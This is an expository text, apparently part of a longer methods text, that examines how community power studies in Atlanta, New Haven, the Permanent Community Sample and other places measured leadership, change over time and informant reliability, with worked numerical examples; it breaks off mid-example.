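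The larger gap in the data came from organizations without an interview, 63 in Altneustadt and 24 in Towertown. If one leader's report is enough to reveal a tie, the researchers had no information on 30 percent of the possible pairs in Altneustadt and about 5 percent in Towertown. Even so, the contrast in shared leaders is probably real. If all 63 missing organizations in Altneustadt had reported no shared leaders, the density would have fallen to 710 ÷ (114 × 113), or about 0.055, which is still nearly four times the figure for Towertown. Only very unusual answers from Towertown's 24 missing organizations could have raised its density that high.

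### Contact or influence?

A tie shows that two people or organizations had some dealings, which is much less than Dahl's definition of power requires. In both towns the media were prominent in the information network, as expected, since newspapers gather and pass on information. The local newspapers in both towns were also among the ten organizations most often named as powerful. Contact and reputation therefore gave similar results for newspapers, but neither measure shows that a newspaper changed anyone's mind.

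Agreement between people with ties does not show influence either. If Bernd and Anna both favour the industrial site, one may have persuaded the other, or they may have become business partners because they already thought alike. A single survey can't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would have to ask people their views before and after an issue became active, and see whether those who changed had moved toward the views of the people they talked to. News that reached everyone at once could produce the same movement, so the researcher would also need to compare those who changed with people who started with similar views but had different contacts.

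Distinguishing kinds of tie helps a little. Baldassarri and Diani (2007) studied voluntary associations in Glasgow and Bristol and separated "social bonds", which involve a shared identity, from "transactions", which are more instrumental. In both cities associations formed dense clusters of social bonds, with fewer transactions bridging the clusters. Counting both kinds of tie as one would hide the difference between a group that lends another its meeting room once a year and a group whose members regard the other's cause as their own.

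### The cost of asking and the limits of records

Asking about ties takes a long time because the number of possible ties multiplies as a network grows. With 77 agents and 101 organizations in Towertown, there were 7,700 possible ties of each kind, or 23,100 for three kinds. Doubling both the agents and the organizations would roughly quadruple that. Researchers can shorten the interview by asking each person for only their few most important contacts, but they will miss many of the weaker ties that connect separate groups.

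Researchers can use records instead of interviews to study networks, including those of people who have died. Benz and colleagues collected biographical data on 2,164 members of the business elite in Basel, Geneva and Zurich for six years between 1890 and 2000, an average of about 120 people per city and year. They used shared affiliations to build the networks and also mapped where people lived. Membership lists are useful for restudies too. Lewis's *Persistence and Change in Interorganizational Elite Networks*, for example, repeated research on a small midwestern community after twelve years.

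Records are best at capturing ties such as shared leaders, which mattered in Altneustadt. They would have worked badly in Towertown, where organizations shared few leaders and the powerful organizations stood out by how much information they exchanged. A researcher who relied on membership lists there could have concluded that the town's organizations were barely connected.

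## Atlanta and other places studied twice

A restudy is a second study of the same community, made years later to detect change. Schulze and Clelland could trace office-holding in Michigan back for generations because public records listed the officeholders. Nobody keeps a public record of reputations or private negotiations, so researchers can usually follow those over time only where an earlier team measured them and explained how.

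Atlanta is a useful case because researchers returned to it several times with different methods. Hunter asked about reputations there around 1950 and went back around 1970. In between, the political scientist M. Kent Jennings repeated part of Hunter's study and added measures of his own. Another political scientist, Clarence Stone, later reconstructed decisions from the 1950s onward.

### Hunter's leaders and Jennings's

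Hunter's 14 judges reduced 175 names to a list of 40 top leaders. He interviewed 27 of the 40 and added five people who were not on the list but received at least four nominations. In *Atlanta*, Domhoff treats this as evidence that the list did not constrain the people Hunter interviewed. They did feel free to name others, but endorsing a listed name is easier than thinking of a missing one, so the list could still have affected the results.

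In *Community Influentials* (1964), Jennings again asked people whom they considered influential. According to Domhoff, Jennings's main survey found 57 of the 59 people named in his pilot study, including 23 (85 percent) of Hunter's top 27. Those 23 made up at most about 40 percent of Jennings's list, which had at least 57 names. Some of the others may have been further down Hunter's list of 40.

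Jennings also identified economic dominants by the positions they held and studied who took part in each of several issue areas. Most of the people with a reputation for influence had been influential in at least one area, and those with the strongest reputations were the most active. At least 60 percent came from commerce, finance or manufacturing, assuming nobody was counted in two categories. But many economic dominants were missing from the reputational list. Those on it came mainly from locally owned downtown firms outside manufacturing, which fits the pattern in Ypsilanti.

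Secondary accounts of Jennings's book disagree. Rice says that Jennings found pluralism where Hunter had found elitism, while Domhoff calls the results a complete vindication of Hunter. Domhoff is right that the reputational lists largely agreed about the top leaders. He is less convincing when he dismisses the missing dominants. He says Jennings counted only manufacturers and branch-plant managers, but a passage he quotes from Jennings shows that the category included other firms.

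These findings do not show that Atlanta had become more pluralistic, because Hunter had not reconstructed decisions in a way that could be compared with Jennings's issue areas. Hunter had also written that different groups of businessmen led on different issues and that Atlanta had no single pyramid of power, so the specialization Jennings found may have already existed when Hunter studied the city.

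### What Hunter found when he went back

When Hunter returned, he again asked leaders to name the two major issues or projects before the community. In the first study, 23 of 26 leaders named a growth plan from the Central Atlanta Improvement Association, a downtown business group, and 9 named a plan for new highways. Every other issue received fewer than five mentions. About 20 years later, leaders still talked mainly about physical development, but the projects were now a rapid transit system, an airport and a convention and sports centre.

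Because Hunter kept the question the same, this is better evidence of continuity than a comparison between two different methods. But the result depends on whom he asked. In 1950 he also asked 14 professionals who advised on planning and welfare, and they gave housing and slum improvement as many votes as the growth plan. Black leaders named schools and housing in the first study, and housing and jobs in the second. If Hunter's method favoured downtown businessmen in both studies, it would have produced the same priorities even if other groups had gained power.

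At the time of the first study, Atlanta's leaders discussed proposals in two private groups, the 49 Club and the 101 Club. By the early 1970s, the Atlanta Forum, which had both Black and white members, had replaced both clubs. Hunter (1980) compared the earlier leaders with "the new men of power" and examined the roles of Black leaders and white real-estate developers.

The growing number of Black leaders could reflect changes in both the city and the method. Hunter interviewed 34 Black leaders for his first study but kept them separate from the main list. Yet Black residents already made up more than a quarter of the city's voters in the late 1940s, after Georgia's whites-only primary ended and a registration drive added nearly 20,000 names to the rolls. If a researcher compared Hunter's main list with a later one that included everybody, part of the apparent increase would come from merging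 two lists. A fair comparison would combine Hunter's two early lists or keep Black and white leaders separate at both dates.

| Study of Atlanta | What the researcher measured | Earlier measurement to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Jennings, 1964 | Reputation | Hunter's first study |
| Jennings, 1964 | Economic position and part taken in issues | None |
| Hunter's return, about 1970 | Leaders' main concerns | Hunter's first study |
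| Stone, 1976 | Urban renewal decisions, 1950–1970 | None |
| Stone, 1989 | Policy into the 1980s | Stone's 1976 study |

Stone's second book covered a period when Black politicians had won the mayor's office and seats on the council. According to Domhoff, Stone found that this had little or no effect on the growth coalition, the alliance of downtown landowners, businesses and officials who wanted development. A researcher using the positional method would have reported a dramatic change in who governed Atlanta, while one who looked at which projects went ahead might have reported almost none. Both could be right, since new officials may gain office without changing who benefits from development.

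### New Haven: new evidence about the same years

Domhoff's work on New Haven is a reanalysis rather than a restudy, because he examined the years Dahl had already covered. His results show how much a finding can change when only the definitions and evidence differ, but not whether power changed after Dahl left.

Dahl counted families as social notables if they had attended a debutante ball in 1951, 1958 or 1959. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff instead counted families that belonged to at least one of three private clubs. He then checked both definitions against Dahl's list of 238 economic notables.

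| Definition of the social elite | Families | Economic notables included | Share of the 238 | Economic notables per 100 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a debutante ball (Dahl) | 231 | 24 | 10% | 10 |
| Belonged to one of three clubs (Domhoff) | About 1,350 | About 102 | 43% | 8 |

If one researcher had used the first definition in 1959 and another had used the second in 1979, they could have reported that business and high society were merging. But the change in definition would have quadrupled the overlap even if club and board memberships had stayed the same.

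The larger overlap is also weaker evidence against Dahl than it appears, because Domhoff's social elite was nearly six times as large as Dahl's and would have included more economic notables even if membership had nothing to do with business. Economic notables made up a slightly smaller share of Domhoff's elite than of Dahl's. A comparison within Domhoff's network of business directors and lawyers is more persuasive. Of its 319 members, 56 percent belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 80 percent of the 91 New Haven residents among them who sat on two or more boards.

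Domhoff also had transcripts of Dahl's interviews and archives that Dahl had not seen. Dahl credited Edward Logue, the city's development administrator, with drawing the boundaries of a bold downtown renewal project. But Logue had told Dahl that the city's largest bank would support the project only if officials did it "right", and one of Logue's lawyers said the bank had wanted a bigger plan. Letters in the archives showed that Senator Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee, had pressed the federal housing agency to approve New Haven's applications.

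Domhoff concludes that the bank and Yale ruled New Haven while the mayor and Logue governed it. The new evidence shows that the bank influenced the project's size and that Dahl underestimated its influence, but it doesn't show that the bank could get whatever it wanted. Even with the bank's support, the project stalled while a few businessmen manoeuvred for advantage and small shopkeepers protested. The developer then withdrew, and officials had to turn to Yale for a $4.5 million loan.

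Because archives often open years later, a restudy may have better evidence about the earlier period than the original researchers did. Domhoff thought researchers could rarely use the decisional method properly until they had archival documents. If he was right, comparing an old study based on interviews with a new one based on archives is risky. The old study should first be checked in the way Domhoff checked Dahl's.

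### A midwestern town after twelve years

Perrucci and Pilisuk (1970), in *Leaders and Ruling Elites*, studied a small midwestern community by looking for leaders who connected its organizations. Their use of network ideas was simpler than that in Altneustadt, where researchers mapped several kinds of tie. Twelve years later, Lewis repeated the study and also examined the leaders' resources.

Lewis's pool of organizations and leaders was more than twice as large as the original. She again found a small group of people who linked organizations, and within it a smaller group with close business and social ties and similar values. But the individuals were different, and the organizations they represented had changed somewhat, with far more from private business.

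Lewis's results distinguish three kinds of change. A change of persons means new people lead. A change of organizations means leaders come from different firms, churches, agencies or clubs. A change of structure means the pattern of ties or the distribution of influence is different, for example because a few people no longer connect most of the important organizations. Lewis found changes of persons and organizations but concluded that the overall structure had persisted.

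New Haven provides a rough baseline for how much turnover to expect among individuals. Domhoff found 139 people who were both on Dahl's list of economic notables and in his own business network. Another 14 would have been in both if they had not died or left their directorships between 1958 and 1959. That is a loss of about 9 percent (14 ÷ 153) in roughly a year. At that rate, a group of 20 would have six or seven of its original members left after twelve years.

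Turnover can be faster when leadership depends on posts in local associations, whose presidents often serve only a year or two. Nix, Dressel and Bates (1977), in *Changing Leaders and Leadership Structure*, found rapid turnover among the leaders of a rural county within six years and linked it largely to people taking and leaving positions in community groups. They thought changes in the leadership structure took longer. Power seemed more dispersed as work in the county became more specialized, but they acknowledged that they could not truly test their model with their data.

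In 1962 David Booth and Charles Adrian published a replication study of "Community A", a midwestern city that George Belknap and Ralph Smuckler had written about in 1956. Many leaders can be replaced in about six years, so a different list of names would not by itself suggest a new power structure.

Lewis's finding that the structure persisted also needs a stricter test, because some people will connect several organizations by chance. Suppose a town fills each of its 2,000 leading posts at random from the same 2,000 eligible people. About 38 people will hold four or more posts. In a town with twice as many posts and people, about 76 will. Finding a small group like this at both dates is therefore weak evidence of a lasting elite. The social ties and shared values that Lewis found within the inner group are better evidence, since random appointments would not produce them.

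The shift toward private business could partly reflect a change in the pool of organizations studied. Suppose the first study covered 400 organizations, including 100 businesses, while the second used a better directory and covered 850, including 425 businesses. If the 20 leaders in each study came evenly from all the organizations, the number from business would rise from 5 to 10, though business had gained no special advantage. If the town had really gained businesses, the change would be real, but it would be a change in the local economy and not necessarily in how organizations chose their leaders.

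### What would show a trend?

Researchers first need to ask the same questions each time, because a small difference in wording can change who appears to be in charge. In Atlanta, most of the 27 leaders Hunter interviewed considered the chairman of Coca-Cola the city's most important leader. But when he asked who would be best to head a new policy committee, 21 chose the chairman of the power company. Domhoff explains that the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs. If one survey had asked the first question and a later survey the second, power would have appeared to pass from one company to the other.

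Researchers can also change what they look at. Robert and Helen Lynd wrote little about the dominance of one manufacturing family in *Middletown* (1929), their first book on Muncie, Indiana. In *Middletown in Transition* (1937), after fieldwork during the Depression, they gave the "X family" a whole chapter. The Depression may have increased the family's power, or the Lynds may have become better at noticing it. Another team studied Muncie in the late 1970s and repeated many of the Lynds' survey questions, but it was more interested in family life, religion and work than in who ran the town.

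The boundary also has to stay the same, including who is eligible for the list and how far the community extends. By the 1950s most of New Haven's notables lived in the suburbs, according to Domhoff. A researcher who counted only city residents at each date would have found fewer and fewer notables as people moved out, even if they still ran the same downtown firms. Keeping the old boundary can also be misleading if most of the city's business moves outside it. Calculating the result with both the old and new boundaries is safer.

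Measurement error can also make leadership seem to change more than it did. Suppose a researcher surveys two similar panels of informants a month apart, and their lists of 40 leaders share 32 names, or 80 percent. Ten years later, a third panel's list shares only 24 names, or 60 percent, with the first. If leadership barely changed in the first month, measurement error accounts for much of the difference between the first and third lists. Assuming that errors at the two dates are unrelated, about three-quarters of the leaders probably remained (60 ÷ 80), so about 10 of the 40 were replaced, not 16.

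Few community studies have measured this error, though researchers ran a retest in El Paso, Texas. In Atlanta, 57 of the 59 names from Jennings's pilot study reappeared in the main survey. That suggests high reliability, but a longer list in the main survey would also have made it easier to include nearly everyone from the pilot. Reputations can be consistent from one survey to the next and still be out of date, as Given and Mitchell found in Newtown. A reputational restudy after only a few years could therefore miss a real change in who has influence.

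Two dates are not enough to distinguish a trend from a temporary change. In the autumn of 1966, after disorder in two Black neighbourhoods, Atlanta's mayor promised 17,000 homes for people with low and moderate incomes, 9,800 of them within two years. According to Domhoff, Stone found that the city's renewal programme then appeared to have changed completely, but the city built only a few thousand of the homes. A researcher who compared 1956 with the end of 1966 could have reported that poor neighbourhoods had gained power. A further study a few years later would have shown that the city had not kept its promise.

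More dates also make it less likely that chance will look like a trend. If a measure varies at random from one study to the next, it will be higher at the second of two dates half the time, but it will rise at every step across five dates only one time in 120. The dates must be far enough apart that one event or unusual issue does not affect several measurements.

Lewis found that outside corporations had less local influence than other research had suggested, but some of the leaders who were gaining influence were evidence to the contrary. She thought external control might be more predominant in another ten years. A third study at that point could test her prediction by counting how many linking leaders worked for outside firms, provided it used both her list of organizations and an updated one.

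## The Permanent Community Sample: one survey in fifty-one American cities

Atlanta was also one of 51 American cities that Terry Clark, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, compared in a 1968 article in the *American Sociological Review*. Clark wrote that "systematic differences" in decision-making had begun to emerge once researchers studied two or more communities, and he asked what predisposes a community toward one pattern or another (quoted in Hartling 1974, *Structural Correlates of Community Innovation*). To answer this, he needed the same information from many cities, so he used a survey short enough to repeat in each.

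The cities came from the Permanent Community Sample, which the National Opinion Research Center kept for repeated comparative surveys. The archive record of the data, Clark's *Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* (2008), covers cities of 50,000 to 750,000 people in 22 states. These population limits exclude New York, Chicago and places as small as Ypsilanti. The sample includes large central cities, such as Pittsburgh and St. Louis, and suburbs, such as Euclid, outside Cleveland. Nine of the 51 are in California, and several others are neighbours, including Minneapolis and St. Paul. Neighbouring cities often share employers, newspapers and state laws, so these 51 provide somewhat less evidence than 51 unrelated cities would.

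### Who answered, and what Clark asked

Clark chose his informants by the offices they held. The usual figure is eleven per city, but the archive record lists eight and names only seven: the mayor, the chairmen of the Democratic and Republican parties, the president of the largest bank, a leading newspaper editor or publisher, the president of the Chamber of Commerce and a labour leader. The three beyond those eight were probably specialists: the health commissioner, the urban renewal director and the head of a recent hospital fund drive. The total would be 408 interviews at eight per city, or 561 at eleven.

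The number of informants matters because interviewing more people produces more names. If each informant has a 10 percent chance of mentioning a particular minor participant, the chance that at least one does is 57 percent with eight informants and 69 percent with eleven. A city where three interviews were not completed could therefore look more centralized than it was.

The score used four issues: urban renewal, the election of the mayor, air pollution control and the antipoverty program. For each one, informants described who began, supported and opposed the action, and who decided the outcome. The survey also covered race relations, health, education, and industrial and economic development.

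Clark called his procedure an "ersatz decisional method". Like Dahl, he asked who prevailed in particular decisions, but he relied on a few informants' accounts instead of reconstructing each dispute. His method therefore shares a weakness with the reputational method, because informants may credit whoever they assume was behind a decision.

### From answers to a score

Clark considered power more decentralized when more actors took part in each issue and fewer took part in several issues. An invented city, Lakeport, shows how a researcher can combine these two ideas in one number. The table counts offices and organizations instead of named people.

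| Issue | Began it | Supported it | Opposed it | Prevailed | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban renewal | Mayor | Chamber of Commerce, newspaper | Homeowners' group | Mayor | 4 |
| Mayoral election | Democratic Party | Unions, newspaper | Republican Party, Chamber of Commerce | Democratic Party | 5 |
| Air pollution | Health department | Newspaper | Steel company | Steel company | 3 |
| Antipoverty program | Mayor | Churches, unions | Homeowners' group | Mayor | 4 |

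An actor who appears twice in the same row counts once. The four issues then have 16 participants in total, an average of 4.0 per issue. But some actors took part in more than one issue, so Lakeport has only 10 different actors. Dividing 10 by the four issues gives a score of 2.5.

Unlike the average of 4.0, the second figure reflects how much the actors overlap across issues. If the same four actors had taken part in every issue, the average would still be 4.0, but the score would fall to 1.0. If each issue had involved four entirely different actors, the score would be 4.0. A city can therefore have a low score because few actors take part in anything or because the same ones take part in everything. A researcher should publish both parts of the calculation so that readers can distinguish these cases.

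### Larger cities and reformed governments

Clark found that decision-making was more decentralized in larger cities. Aiken and Alford (1968), in *Community Structure and Mobilization*, report that he also found a high correlation between centralized decision-making and the institutions of reformed city government. Reformers had persuaded many American cities to hire a professional city manager, remove party labels from local ballots and elect council members "at large", meaning by the votes of the whole city instead of separate districts.

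This could mean that reform concentrates power. A manager can settle matters that would otherwise require deals among ward politicians, and a group strong in one neighbourhood has less chance of winning a citywide seat.

The choice of issues could also have produced part of the link. One of Clark's four issues was the election of the mayor, and parties are less likely to take part in an election without party labels. If neither party had been active in Lakeport's election and everything else had stayed the same, the city would have had 8 different actors and a score of 2.0. In some cities with a manager, the council chooses one of its own members as mayor, which leaves even fewer actors to name. Recalculating the score without the election would test whether reform centralizes the rest of a city's decisions.

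*Community structure and leadership structure* compared 39 communities and partly replicated Clark's analysis. It confirmed the relationship with population and found that an index of government reform was the best predictor of leadership structure. Leadership tended to be less decentralized where government was more reformed. The reform index was the only predictor in the comparison that did not describe a city's population or economy.

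### Why did decentralized cities spend more?

Clark found that cities with more decentralized decision-making had higher general spending and higher spending on urban renewal. He had expected decentralized cities to accomplish less. According to Aiken and Alford's summary, he reasoned that when many independent groups share power, they coordinate poorly unless the city has "integrative mechanisms" that bring them together.

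He explained this by how fragile different decisions are. Opponents can easily defeat a fragile decision, such as a proposal to add fluoride to the water supply, so a centralized leadership has a better chance of getting it through. Ordinary budgets and urban renewal are less fragile, partly because officials can divide the benefits among many groups. If five groups each want a project costing $10 per resident, a leader who needs the support of only two can spend just $20 per resident, while one who needs all five may have to spend $50.

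This is a plausible account of city budgets, but Clark proposed it after seeing the results. Both outputs he measured were of the less fragile kind, so they could not show whether centralization helps with fragile ones. A researcher could test the idea by comparing the same 51 cities on fluoridation, where the relationship should reverse if Clark was right.

Cities with more Catholic residents spent more, which Clark had not predicted either. In a 1975 article, he attributed the higher spending mainly to Irish politicians, who had often built support by distributing public jobs. Religion and ethnicity could also distort the link between decentralization and spending, because older industrial cities often had large Catholic populations along with strong parties, powerful unions and expensive public services.

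Aiken and Alford also saw a logical contradiction in Clark's treatment of reformed government as both a source of centralization and an integrative mechanism that made up for decentralization. But both claims could be true, because hiring a manager could reduce the number of groups with power and also help the remaining groups work together. Still, the two effects are very difficult to separate. A researcher would have to compare decentralized cities that have managers with decentralized cities that don't, and if reform and centralization go together as strongly as Clark found, few of the 51 cities will be decentralized and have a manager.

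General spending is also hard to compare across cities. Some American city governments run the public schools, while others leave them to a separate school district with its own taxes. If two cities each spend $200 per resident on everything except schools, and one also spends $150 on schools, that city appears to spend 75 percent more, although its residents may receive the same services. It may also have more actors, because school officials and teachers have a reason to take part in city politics. The archived data include separate figures for education, health, culture and welfare, so researchers can at least check whether the relationship appears within single categories.

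### Are four issues enough?

Any four issues are a small sample of those a city decides. Suppose that, across cities, the number of actors on one issue correlates at 0.2 with the number on another. The average number of actors over four issues would have a reliability of only 0.50, and the average over eight would have a reliability of 0.67.

With the four-issue score, a true correlation of 0.50 between decentralization and spending would appear as only about 0.35, even if spending were measured without error. A weak correlation from a short survey is therefore poor evidence that decentralization doesn't matter.

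The survey covered eight subjects, and there are 70 ways to choose four of them. If the answers are detailed enough, researchers could test how much the choice affected the results by calculating scores for all 70 combinations and checking whether the same cities remain near the top.

### The same issues in every city

Asking about the same issues in every city prevents the researcher from choosing issues that make one city look elitist and another pluralist. But the same issue can mean different things in different cities. Los Angeles County had run an air pollution control district since 1947, so a resident of Pasadena or Long Beach, both in the sample, might have named county officials or no one when asked about air pollution. In Gary or Pittsburgh, the same question concerned the steel industry, on which much of the local economy depended. A low number of actors could therefore reflect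 a lack of local authority, a lack of controversy or one company's ability to keep the subject off the agenda.

Cities without an urban renewal programme are a more serious problem, because they spend nothing on renewal and probably have few actors to name for that issue. If Lakeport had no programme, its average would fall from 4.0 actors to 3.0 when divided by all four issues. Low averages and low renewal spending would then tend to occur in the same cities, even if power had no effect on spending. Dividing by the number of active issues would prevent that fall, but it would raise the other score from 2.5 to 3.3, because all four actors in the renewal dispute also took part in other issues.

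Among cities with programmes, a large programme will probably attract more supporters and opponents than a small one, since it threatens more homes and offers more contracts. Higher spending could then increase the number of actors, rather than more actors leading to higher spending. The simplest safeguard is to leave urban renewal out of the score when using the score to predict urban renewal spending.

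### Counting actors without weighing them

In Lakeport, the steel company defeated both the health department and the newspaper, but all three count equally in the city's score. If a tenants' group had joined the fight against urban renewal and lost, the score would have risen from 2.5 to 2.75, even though nobody's influence over the result would have changed.

A researcher could instead look at who won. The mayor won two of Lakeport's four issues, and the Democratic Party and the steel company won one each, so their shares are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The squares of these shares add up to 0.375, and 1 divided by 0.375 is about 2.7. Although ten actors took part, the victories were as concentrated as if about 2.7 actors had shared them equally.

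That calculation treats every issue as equally important, and four issues provide very few victories to count. It also gives an actor no credit for forcing a compromise. But reporting it beside Clark's type of score would distinguish cities where many groups win from those where many only take part.

Aiken and Alford argued that an actor's weight depends on which resources an issue requires. Members, legal powers, money and information all count for more on some issues than on others. In a companion paper on public housing, also called *Community Structure and Mobilization* (Aiken and Alford, 1969), they proposed that an organization is a "center of power" to the extent that it has autonomy, resources and internal unity, whether or not it formally answers to somebody else. This definition helps decide which organizations to count as separate actors. If the urban renewal agency can set its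 own policy and bargain with the mayor, it should count separately. If it only carries out the mayor's instructions, it should not, because it isn't an independent source of influence.

### Many possible explanations for 51 cases

Even with 51 independent cities, a correlation must reach about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If similarities among neighbouring cities left only as much information as 35 independent cities, it would have to reach about 0.33.

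Testing more explanations makes accidental findings more likely. If a researcher tests ten characteristics that are unrelated to each other and to spending, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass the 5 percent significance test. A single regression using all ten would, on average, appear to explain 20 percent of the differences in spending among 51 cities. Finding the same result in other samples is therefore better evidence than a good fit in the original one.

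Hartling's findings are another reason for caution, because they suggest that relationships can change with the size of the city. She compared cities that applied to Model Cities, a federal program for poor urban neighbourhoods, with cities of similar population that did not. Measures of poverty and of occupational and ethnic variety were related to applying only in cities of 25,000 to 49,999 people, which would have been too small for Clark's sample. In cities of 50,000 to 99,999, she found almost no significant relationships. Putting Palo Alto and St. Louis in the same equation means assuming that city size does not change how other characteristics are related to the outcome.

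### Did the results hold elsewhere?

The closest check on the spending result used 31 communities that earlier researchers had studied. Aiken and Alford describe how Aiken classified the communities' power structures as pyramidal, factional, coalitional or amorphous. The communities with more dispersed power had obtained more federal money for poverty programs, urban renewal and low-rent housing, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.43. *Community Power and Community Mobilization* also used 31 published community studies and related a scale of how widely power was spread to four federal programs.

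These correlations support the direction of Clark's result, but they are imprecise. With 31 independent cases, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with true values from about 0.09 to 0.68, and one of 0.16 with values from about −0.21 to 0.49. The original researchers had also used different methods, which may explain some of the reported differences in power structure.

Aiken and Alford compared 676 cities, but they relied on form of government and other statistics instead of interviews about power. Like Amos Hawley's earlier research on urban renewal, their comparisons could show which kinds of city took part in federal programs but did not directly measure who influenced the decision to take part.

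| Study | Cities | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 1968 | 51 | Decentralized decision-making and spending | Decentralized cities spent more |
| Aiken, in Aiken and Alford | 31 | Dispersed power and federal funds | Positive correlations, 0.16 to 0.43 |
| Aiken and Alford, poverty programs | 676 | Form of government and federal money per resident | Unreformed cities obtained more |
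| Aiken and Alford, public housing | 676 | Form of government and participation in federal housing programs | Unreformed cities built more or entered earlier |
| Hartling | Matched applicants and non-applicants | Form of government and applying to Model Cities | Generally no significant relationship |

The two larger studies fit Clark's findings if reformed government means centralized power, as it seemed to in his sample. But both found that larger and older cities did more, after allowing for the other characteristics they measured. Old cities may have had more groups able to push for a programme, or simply more bad housing and more officials experienced in applying for grants.

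Hartling's result is less favourable, although she studied an earlier stage. She separated the decision to apply for federal money from getting it and from carrying out the project. She also noted Clark's own observation that urban renewal depended heavily on outside funds. A city that never applied and a city that the federal government turned down may both have spent nothing, but only the second had agreed on a request. Decentralization might make it harder for a city to agree on a request but easier to gather support once it had a grant, and total spending would combine the two effects.

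### One survey cannot establish what came first

Clark arranged his variables in a causal order, in which a city's characteristics shape its decision-making, which affects its spending. But the same correlations could arise because high spending attracts groups that want a share of it, or because being old and densely built gives a city both many organized groups and a large renewal programme.

Keeping a permanent sample of cities made a better test possible. Researchers could measure each city's decentralization and spending in one year, then see whether decentralized cities increased their spending more over the next five years than others that had started at the same spending level. They would still need to allow for changes in federal grants and the local economy, but later spending could not have caused the earlier decentralization score. Clark and Lorna Ferguson returned to the Permanent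 Community Sample in *City Money* (1983), a book about how cities coped with financial strain, and Clark later extended his comparisons to other countries.

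## Key informants: accuracy and cost

In each of his 51 cities, Clark interviewed eight to eleven key informants, chosen because their positions gave them knowledge of the city. Unlike residents polled on whether they trust the mayor, who speak only for themselves, informants describe the whole city and can get the facts wrong. The president of the Chamber of Commerce, for example, might report that the unions opposed a plan when they didn't. The usual margin of error for a poll doesn't apply to informants' answers, because Clark didn't select them at random.

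Asking informants is also a poor substitute for asking residents what they want. McKenna, Iwasaki and colleagues (2011), in *Key informants and community members in community-based participatory research*, compared the two groups' views on health issues and warned that relying too heavily on informants misrepresents the community. A labour leader may know exactly which unions fought a plan but be wrong about what their members thought of it.

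### Choosing informants by position

In *The Key Informant Technique*, Tremblay (1957) observed that anthropologists used informants extensively but had seldom explained how they planned the interviews. In one phase of the Stirling County Study, he used informants to identify the poorest and wealthiest communities in a county. Informants suit that kind of question because people who travel all over a county for work can compare places that most residents rarely visit.

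A researcher who chooses informants by position lists the offices in advance and interviews whoever holds them. This gives every city the same kinds of informant and stops interviewers from picking the people who are easiest to talk to. But the holder of an office can see more of local politics in one city than in another. The editor of a daily paper in Pittsburgh has reporters at city hall, while the editor in a suburb may run only a weekly that prints school notices.

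The informant's role can also affect the answer, a problem Michael Houston and Seymour Sudman examined in a 1975 assessment of the method. Suppose that, across all the cities in a survey, mayors name 8 important actors on average, editors 7, labour leaders 6 and bank presidents 3. A typical city then averages 6. If the bank president in one typical city refuses the interview, that city's average rises to 7, and it looks more decentralized than other typical cities. Researchers can prevent this by comparing each informant with others in the same role before averaging. The correction fails if, for example, bank presidents know a lot about small cities and little about large ones.

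Krannich and Humphrey (1986), in *Using Key Informant Data in Comparative Community Research*, found that few researchers had compared ways of choosing informants. Data from their study of how small urban places mobilized for growth gave mixed support to the claim that several informants per place provide reliable and valid information.

### How many informants does a city need?

Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993), in *Conducting Interorganizational Research Using Key Informants*, noted that several researchers had recommended multiple informants as a way to improve reliability and validity. The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much reliability improves:

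reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of informants and r is the reliability of one informant. We can estimate r by taking two informants in each city and correlating their scores across cities. If r is 0.3, then 30 percent of the variation in single informants' scores comes from differences between cities on which informants agree, and 70 percent comes from their individual errors. Averaging three informants leaves the 0.3 unchanged but divides the 0.7 by three, to about 0.23. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.23), or 0.56. With eleven informants it is 0.83.

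The gains in reliability from adding informants shrink quickly. Going from one informant to three raises reliability by 0.26, but raising it by another 0.26 takes eight more. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 informants per city.

The formula assumes that informants are equally reliable and make unrelated errors. If the mayor and the party chairman discussed the questions beforehand, the formula counts them as two informants, but they provide less information than two people who answered independently.

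### Averaging is not the only way to combine answers

Researchers can average informants' answers to a question such as how many groups took part in a decision, but they need a different rule for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a city ever tried to recruit a factory. Schwartz, Bridger and Hyman (2001), in *A Validity Assessment of Aggregation Methods for Multiple Key Informant Survey Data*, tested four rules for turning informants' answers into a community score. One of the more accurate was to record a yes if any informant said yes.

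Recording an event when even one informant reports it makes sense if informants are much more likely to miss an event than to invent one. Suppose each of five informants has a 40 percent chance of knowing about a real recruitment effort and a 2 percent chance of reporting one that never happened. Accepting any yes detects 92 percent of real efforts, but it also records a false effort in about 10 percent of the cities that made none. Requiring a majority almost eliminates these false records but detects only 32 percent of real efforts.

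Accepting a yes from any one informant may work less well for questions about influence. If each of five informants has a 20 percent chance of wrongly crediting the Chamber of Commerce with blocking a tax, this rule will produce a false report 67 percent of the time.

Another approach gives more weight to informants who know more. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate each informant's knowledge without knowing the correct answers. The method assumes that people who know the answer will agree with one another, while people who are guessing will agree only by chance.

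Suppose informants A and B give the same answer to 74 percent of a long list of yes-or-no questions, A and C agree on 70 percent, and B and C on 65 percent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 removes the agreement expected from guessing and leaves 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. In the model, each figure is the product of two informants' chances of knowing an answer, so A's chance is √(0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30), or 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so A's answers should count the most.

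The method requires informants to answer independently, and it recovers what Romney and colleagues call the "correct cultural response". This shared belief is what an anthropologist wants to measure when studying which illnesses people consider contagious, but in a study of power it may be false. If all the other informants downtown wrongly think the Chamber blocked the tax, the one who knows it didn't will appear to be the least knowledgeable.

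### More informants do not remove a shared bias

Memory is one likely source of shared mistakes, because informants in a study of past decisions have to recall who took part. Bernard et al. (1984), in *The Problem of Informant Accuracy*, reviewed research on how well people recall child care, visits to healers and doctors, and contacts with others, and found the results discouraging for studies that depend on recall. If informants all remember the mayor who cut the ribbon and forget the lawyer who drafted the agreement, interviewing more of them won't correct the omission.

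Suppose that, in the earlier example, only 0.2 of the 0.3 on which informants agree reflects real differences in power, and the other 0.1 comes from a bias that informants in the same city share, such as the slant of the local newspaper. Suppose too that this bias varies between cities and is unrelated to how power is really distributed.

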